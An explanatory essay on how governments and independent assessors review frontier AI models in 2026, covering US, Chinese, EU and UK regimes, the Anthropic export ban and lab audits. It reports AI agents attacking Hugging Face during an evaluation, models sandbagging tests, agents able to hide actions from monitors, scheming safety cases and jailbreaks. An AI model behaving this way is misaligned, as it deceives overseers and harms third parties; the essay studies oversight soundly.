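President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government.

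The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. A 90-day review was considered in an earlier plan, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026).

The 30 days come before the first step of a staged release. The order sets no period before public release for reviewing what the trusted partners find. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers might decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to identify the risks. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is bad at hacking could escape review even if it is dangerously good at helping a novice make a biological weapon.

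### China and the European Union

China comes closest to requiring government approval before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public that could influence public opinion. The provider has to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. In practice, officials test the service themselves and providers wait for the result before launching, so the process works much like licensing, although it is officially only a filing.

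In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, a technical document that describes what the assessment measures. It lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and copyright infringement. The provider draws at least 1,000 test questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer, so a model that refuses everything cannot pass.

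A service can therefore pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but it would be far too lax for help with weapons. The test also rewards political obedience, so a pass is only partly evidence of safety. The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later, and the total has presumably grown much larger since. These figures show that a government can review many AI services, but they leave out the services that failed, so they don't show how strict the review is.

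The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't need permission to release the model.

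The Act gives the Commission enforcement powers over these models from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model, and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, whereas California's SB 53 caps each fine at $1 million.

These duties also apply to open-weight models above the threshold. The Commission could stop companies from offering such a model in Europe, but it could not recall copies that had already been downloaded.

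| | What the developer submits | To whom | When | Can the government block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The model, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Not under the order |
| China | Assessment results and access to the service | The CAC's provincial and national offices | Before public launch; often takes months | Yes |
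| European Union | A notification and documents; the model on demand | The European Commission | Notification within two weeks of reaching the threshold; no waiting period | Not in advance, but it can require withdrawal |
| Britain | The model, if the developer agrees | UK AISI | By agreement with each developer | No |

### How Washington blocked a model without a licensing law

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government used a different law to take two newly released Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use them. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that his letter relied on a 2018 export law, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that matter to national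 security.

The ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for all customers. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, explains that a trusted government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reported a jailbreak that gave Fable 5 the abilities of the less restricted Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar ones.

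The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 from 28 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

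A government that can do this has a power of approval, whatever the wording of its order. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay from June, argued that the voluntary programme had been a licensing regime from the start, and cited GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had limited to a small group of companies at the government's request. A company can refuse a request more easily than an order, but it will probably comply if it has just watched a rival lose its main product.

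The ban shows how useful it is for a developer to keep the weights private. The government acted within days of the release, and the models became unavailable. If Anthropic had published the weights, Lutnick's letter would have achieved very little. However, the public never saw evidence that would settle whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious or, as Anthropic claimed, ordinary. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

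By autumn the administration had moved towards what Trump called "self-policing". On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. In early December the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

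### Whether a secret review can earn trust

The administration finished its framework for the voluntary reviews by its early August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the public still couldn't read the framework. The White House doesn't appear to have published it since.

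Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings, several of whom described the contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and a detailed log of who uses it. Officials from several agencies review the model, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones planned for release, which reduces the risk of testing one model and releasing another.

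The White House didn't let even the companies scan or photograph the final document, so they had to rely on memory. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September adds that the document contained no process for reporting incidents to the public. Much of the industry also didn't know who the "trusted partners" were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

There are good reasons to keep part of such a review secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models on them, and attackers would learn which techniques the government worries about most. But a reviewer can keep the questions secret and still publish the rules. Medical licensing boards do this with their exams, publishing the subjects covered, the pass mark and what happens to candidates who fail.

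In an open letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including groups on the left and the right, ask the government to publish the standards, requirements and structure of its review. They accept that it may need to withhold some portions of the framework. Semafor reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it.

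A review can prevent harm even if the public doesn't know how it works, as the administration could point out. If the NSA finds a dangerous ability and the developer repairs its safeguards, the public is safer even if it never hears about it. But if the public doesn't know how the review works, the review's existence gives it no reason to trust the next model more.

Suppose the hospital learns that a company has released a new model. The company may never have submitted the model for review, may have submitted it and heard of no problem, or may have released it despite a warning. The hospital would see the same announcement in each case, so the review gives it almost no basis for trusting the model.

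The hospital relies on experts for much else, but to trust a model by proxy it needs some way to judge those experts, such as a record of what they rejected and whether later events proved them right. The government could provide such a record without revealing any test questions. It could name the models it had examined, state how long it had them and which kinds of risk it covered, and report whether the developer changed anything as a result. Members of Congress with security clearance could check what stays secret.

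### How Britain lost and regained early access

UK AISI publishes much more about its tests, as it did with Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. It has no legal right to access the models. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, and some of that access stopped in September 2026.

Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for UK safety review. People in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* on 25 September that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI either. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold them until the US had finished its own review. The institute said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation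 outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, reports that the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, and ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. When asked about this, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

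The interruption was short and may have done little damage, but it affected testing that outsiders can't replace. Testers with access only to Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, would have had trouble measuring what the model could do once somebody got past its safeguards.

The British institute lost access because the US government asked the developers to wait. No reports suggest that poor work or a leak played a part. A reviewer in that position has to stay on good terms with both the developers and the US government, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. UK AISI's report on Astra suggests that the institute had not softened its criticism by late September. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, but Britain has no major AI developer of its own, and a company that disliked such a law could keep its model out of the country.

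### The case for a power to block

Advisory review can't stop a developer that disagrees with the reviewer or feels pressure to release quickly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily, but a company that had less money or faced a rival's upcoming launch might have released it. A model could also harm people who never used it or agreed to the risk. This is the usual argument for letting a government decide, and it is strongest for published weights, because the developer can't recall them.

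OpenAI and Anthropic both called for federal law in June 2026, but they disagree about whether the government should have the power to block a release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. The full document, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would turn the rules that states have developed into a national framework, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint* (2026), the federal body could assess models and recommend changes but could not approve or block a release.

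One argument for limiting government reviewers to recommendations is that the tests are still unreliable. A bad recommendation wastes some of the developer's time, but letting a bad test decide whether a company may sell its product can do serious harm, either by blocking a safe model or by approving a dangerous one.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it wants governments to have the authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Its June framework would allow this where a model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and impose fines that depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

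In October Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that under the bill the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the loss of human control over the model. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access.

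Anthropic's bill, as reported, would let a developer release a model unless the government showed that the danger was great enough, whereas a licence would require the developer to wait for the government's approval. An understaffed agency would therefore delay every release under a licensing system but almost none under the bill.

The thresholds specify how bad the harm must be, but the published accounts also don't give the probability that would justify a block. The word "imminently" suggests it would have to be high. A model that made it somewhat easier to build a biological weapon over the next two years might never meet that standard, even though such a weapon could kill far more than 50 people. The attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't have met the thresholds either, since nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The bill seems to reserve blocks for emergencies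 and rely on the duties to test and publish to deal with ordinary carelessness.

### The case against approval

The Fable 5 ban is the best evidence that government review could be misused for political ends. One department stopped a major product by letter, without consulting other agencies or publishing its evidence, and then negotiated the terms for its return. Even if the danger was real, an administration could use the same method against a company it disliked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that models need extensive testing but objects to the government choosing a company's customers. China's assessment shows how a safety review can also become a way to control what people read.

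LawAI draws the opposite conclusion from the ban, arguing that it shows the need for a transparent and legally sound process. It considers the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the best attempt so far. This seems right to the extent that the government already has the power to block, because a statute could then require written reasons, deadlines and an appeal to a court, none of which Anthropic appears to have had in June. But a statute would also make the power easier to use, and officials who would have hesitated to stretch an export law might then use that power.

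Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. The three leading laboratories commented on the American framework, while smaller ones had to guess what it contained. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy itself favours the companies that have seen the rules, because they can prepare for them. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that become an anti-competitive "moat" (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

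Anthropic's (2026) proposal partly addresses this by exempting small companies. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The makers of Apertus are far below both financial thresholds, so the proposal would not cover them. Once training becomes cheaper, however, a small company could build a dangerous model and still be exempt. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

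Open models are harder to fit into government review. The American framework excludes them and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. This protects their developers from delay, but it is strange to exempt models that nobody can withdraw while reviewing ones that their developers can. Under a strict approval system, a developer would have to show that its weights were safe even after hostile retraining. Nobody can yet estimate that worst case rigorously, so an honest reviewer might have to refuse every highly capable open model. People could still download models from countries with looser rules.

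The pace of releases also limits how long a review can usefully take. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. A 30-day review would take up 40% of that interval, a significant but bearable delay, particularly if the company could do other work on the model in the meantime. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in about ten months. If a review of GPT-6 Astra took that long and OpenAI kept releasing models at the same rate, the company would finish four more versions before the review ended.

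Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months on average. If that lag held, anyone could download a comparable model six months before the reviewer reached a decision. The lag might grow if rivals couldn't train on the closed model's answers. Even so, a country that reviewed slowly would mostly delay the developers who obeyed its law.

### What drug approval has that AI review lacks

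Supporters of approval often point to the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine this comparison in *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as a minimum amount of experimentation combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. Both parts are needed, because a reviewer has little to base its decision on without good experiments, and a company can ignore the results if it doesn't need a licence.

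Government review before release gives companies a strong reason to produce evidence. A drug company pays for expensive trials because it can't sell the drug otherwise. Patients can then rely on a medicine from a company they have never heard of, and a company that reports side effects honestly doesn't lose customers to a rival that never looked for any. An AI developer that publishes its models' faults can lose customers in this way to one that keeps quiet.

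Carpenter and Ezell nonetheless conclude that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier AI. The first four rows of the table are based on the weaknesses they identify, and the last two on their definition.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A fixed substance and dose for a stated illness | Mostly lacking: developers update models, and customers add tools and further training |
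| Harms that reviewers can describe in advance | Mostly known kinds of injury, which doctors can count | Partly present for hacking and known weapons; lacking for new kinds of harm |
| Harm that stays near the user | Usually | Lacking: one user can harm many strangers, and copies can spread |
| A company that controls the product | Usually the manufacturer | Partly present for closed models; lacking for published weights |
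| Experiments that predict real use | Trials on patients like those who will take the drug | Partly present: tests find common faults but miss rare ones, and models may recognise them |
| A reviewer that can enforce its decision | Established by law | Present in China; improvised in the US; ineffective once weights are public |

The second row is the most difficult. A drug reviewer may not know whether a pill damages the liver, but knows that it might and how to find out. Carpenter and Ezell describe the uncertainty about AI as deeper, because experts can't list all the possible outcomes or give them meaningful probabilities. This uncertainty could justify more caution or less. Either way, it means that a reviewer who certified a model as "safe" would be claiming more than any reviewer could know, though they might accurately certify that it "could not complete this attack with this much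 computing".

Drug trials also miss some rare injuries. The last stage of testing often involves up to about 3,000 people. If none of them suffers a particular injury, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. The same calculation applies when a model shows no faults in a series of trials. Regulators accept this risk with drugs because doctors watch for rare injuries after approval and each injury harms one patient. A rare fault in a model is worse because attackers can use it repeatedly.

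The FDA reviews the safety of experiments as well as products, and in this respect its method suits AI better than the usual proposals do. A company must apply to the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. A similar rule for AI would have applied to OpenAI's cyber evaluation in July. Before it started, someone outside the company would have asked how the agents had been isolated. A review that begins shortly before release is too late to check such precautions before the experiment.

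A government that wanted to require approval now could come closest to meeting the conditions by keeping the approval narrow. It could license a specific version of a closed model, test it for a few dangers that reviewers know how to measure, and require a new review after any substantial change. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests along the way. Such a licence would give the hospital some protection from attackers, but the hospital could not learn from it whether the model leaves allergies out of a summary.

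## Independent assessment with confidential access

A developer can open its confidential records to an independent assessor, who studies them and publishes conclusions that the public can use. Investors rely on accountants in much the same way. The hospital would then have to trust the assessor where it now trusts the developer, so it gains only if the assessor is more trustworthy or has less to hide.

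### Why published information may not be enough

Brundage and colleagues doubt that the public can judge how far to trust frontier developers from transparency alone, and they expect this to get harder. Companies may keep their most dangerous models for internal use or for selected customers, so tests of public products would reveal less. Companies may also publish less about their safeguards, to avoid helping criminals get past them. More capable models may deliberately do badly on tests, which is hard to detect without examining the models' internals.

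They propose an audit in which outsiders with deep access to confidential material check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with a standard. The audit would cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A company may control its best-known model well but an internal one badly. It may loosen a filter after the test, or connect a safe model to tools that make it dangerous. It may also protect its public service but store the weights where a thief can reach them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an internal evaluation, so an audit of OpenAI's public products could have been correct and still missed the danger.

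The argument depends on outsiders being able to see secrets without leaking them. This is a reasonable assumption, because companies already manage it with financial auditors and prospective buyers. It is less certain that assessors will stay honest when the developer controls their access.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four levels and want every audit report to state which level the audit reached. Their cost estimates are very rough. Their dates for the levels are from January 2026, and for the two highest levels they assumed large investments soon afterwards.

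| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they would still assume | Feasibility and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, with and without filters; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | That the company's statements are true | Possible now; $300,000–$600,000 |
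| 2, moderate | Months; some view of the model's internals, samples of training records, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027; several million dollars a year |
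| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Perhaps late 2027; several million dollars a year |

A developer that runs a test four times and reports only the pass in its system card could get through a level 1 audit, because the auditor mostly accepts what the company says. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and reads its records, and so would have a good chance of noticing the three failures.

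Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Even at level 2, the public would have to trust those companies not to lie. Levels 3 and 4 would remove most of the need for that trust, but the public would then depend heavily on the auditors.

Many of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies or could do so, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they may gain if the proposal succeeds. The proposal deals mainly with closed models.

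The EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper suggests three grades of access: sending prompts to the model, seeing some of its internals, and seeing all of them with permission to retrain it. Time is often a tighter limit than access. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is shorter than even a typical level 1 audit.

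### A review of Google DeepMind's argument

Outsiders can sometimes do useful work with almost no confidential access. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming while the company used it internally. To do so, a model would need to be as good at stealth as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

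*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people examined this argument, each for about a day a week over three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise they worked from public documents, which left out a good deal:

- DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold for a single incident: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.
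- They didn't know whether "the model" included the tools and memory connected to it.
- "Internal deployment" might have meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- They had no list of the hazards DeepMind had considered, and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide anything.

The reviewers' most important objection was to the premise about stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no case studies or formal analysis to support this, and offered two counterexamples of disasters that required no concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460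 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold, but CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both were accidents, while DeepMind's safety case concerned a model that causes harm on purpose. But if a careless change can get through ordinary checks and do this much damage, a malicious one presumably can too, even if people identify the culprit the next day.

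The reviewers also observed that some of the abilities DeepMind said its model lacked make products more useful, so developers are trying to improve them. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

Readers don't have to trust these reviewers much, because they can judge for themselves whether CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. But the review couldn't establish how closely DeepMind supervised the model in practice, so the public depends on DeepMind for that as much as before. The reviewers could assess DeepMind's argument only because DeepMind had published it, and they think other developers should publish theirs too.

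### Six days inside OpenAI

Investigators with confidential access can check facts as well as arguments, if they have enough time. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders work on its premises to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent six days there. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI initially gave them two days, then invited them back twice.

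The three investigators had at most 18 working days on site between them. DeepMind's reviewers spent more than four times as long on public documents. OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so each investigator would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day to read them all. The investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

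The investigation still made the public less dependent on OpenAI's account of its own accident, but it was too short to establish why the agents behaved as they did. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and find out whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

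METR and Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, also each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitored its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that this pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this.

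### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models.

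| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and staff; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of training and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities within that run |
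| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", without a fuller definition; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Outside teams have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, but TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* notes that until recently AI companies called in outsiders only shortly before release. The new agreements also cover training and internal use.

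Apollo Research, whose terms are the most detailed, will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These are much better claims to audit than a general assurance that staff monitor models closely, because a single clear example could refute any of the first three.

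This assessment resembles a level 2 audit in length and access, but its scope is narrower. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI will choose which employees the team can talk to, although Apollo Research can suggest names.

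### Whether this is "employee-like access"

Several researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have missed.

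Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He may hold a grudge, because OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, but he knows better than most critics what those investigators needed.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

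The critics are right about the promise. An employee can normally talk to colleagues without asking the company's permission. The access Von Arx describes is close to level 3, at which auditors can interview all relevant staff and read internal messages about safety. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 was at least a year from being feasible. Altman probably promised more than anyone knew how to deliver by November, but OpenAI could have said so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased that the assessments are happening at all and considers the four organisations good choices. He also notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

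In October, METR proposed that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

Some restrictions protect secrets without weakening the findings. During the summer pilot, OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. This seems reasonable, since AI companies worry that evaluators could pass information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out parts of the model's design.

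The list of approved employees is harder to justify. It may save staff time, but it also lets OpenAI keep assessors away from people who disagree with the company. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious warning might therefore say nothing, knowing that OpenAI would learn of the contact.

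### Who may remove a finding

An assessor's report that mentions no fault is reassuring only if the developer couldn't have removed the finding. Suppose assessors examine 1,000 companies, of which 200 have a serious fault, and find the fault in 160 of those. In the last row of the table, 80 companies without a fault also remove material, for ordinary confidentiality reasons.

| What companies remove | Chance of a serious fault when the report mentions none |
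|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% (40 of 840) |
| Half of the serious findings, without a trace | 13% (120 of 920) |
| All of the serious findings, without a trace | 20% (200 of 1,000), the same as before any assessment |
| Half of the serious findings, but the assessor may say that important material is missing | 5% if the assessor doesn't say so (40 of 760); 50% if it does (80 of 160) |

The right to report that the company removed something restores most of an assessment's value, even if the assessor can't describe what was removed.

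OpenAI's arrangements have varied in how much outside researchers can say about redactions. Wijk and colleagues could state that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. In the pilot on monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

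Apollo Research's agreement is better. Apollo Research can publish its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but Apollo Research can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo Research can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

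These terms make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad result completely, but readers may get a conclusion with little of the evidence for it, and would then have to trust Apollo Research's judgement. Brundage and colleagues want to copy a stricter rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies shared their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what confidential information about it METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report itself. It plans to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for new releases, so it can also cover models that are never released publicly.

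### Who pays and who chooses

OpenAI chose all four of its assessors. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of their teams. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, because an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

Refusing payment makes an assessor more independent, but not fully independent. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for this work, although companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models and free use of them. METR can't do most of its work without that access, and a developer could withdraw it after a damaging report.

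Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still uncomfortable for an assessor to evaluate a possible buyer. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, which would be a good reason for OpenAI to work with it but only a weak reason for the public to trust OpenAI more.

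In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors may find it hard to stay under this limit because there are so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want research into other ways of paying, and would require outside funding from level 3 upwards. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for easy terms. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The United States created such a body for financial auditors after Enron collapsed.

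In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that gives developers a reason to hire assessors. OpenAI says it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that disliked an assessor's findings could probably end the arrangement without legal consequences. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health care. The hospital could ask for the same in its own contracts, though a single hospital has little influence over a frontier developer.

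Buyers need some signal of this kind. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so pay less for all of them. It cites a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

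They propose an independent certificate based on how a system performs in actual use, including whether it is beneficial. This would suit the hospital better than OpenAI's four assessments, none of which covers medical summaries. A certifier could count how often summaries omit allergies at several hospitals and compare suppliers. But it would need results from real patients, so it couldn't certify a new model on the day it was released.

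### Whether the assessor tested the right system

An assessor's honest report may still describe a different system from the one people use. A hospital using an open model can compare hashes to confirm that the assessor tested the same weights, but it can't do this with a closed model.

At level 2, auditors would look for statistical patterns in a model's answers and check that the public version shows the same patterns. At level 4, chips would sign a record of what they were running, as in attested training. A related method lets an assessor and a developer run a test together without revealing their secrets to each other. The organisation OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that weren't in public use.

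Brundage and colleagues also want each certificate to name the model version and safeguards it covers, and to lapse when either changes materially. This matters for Apollo Research's four-month assessment because, at its recent pace, OpenAI will release at least one new model before the assessment ends. Findings about how the company trains and monitors its models should stay useful for longer than findings about any single model.
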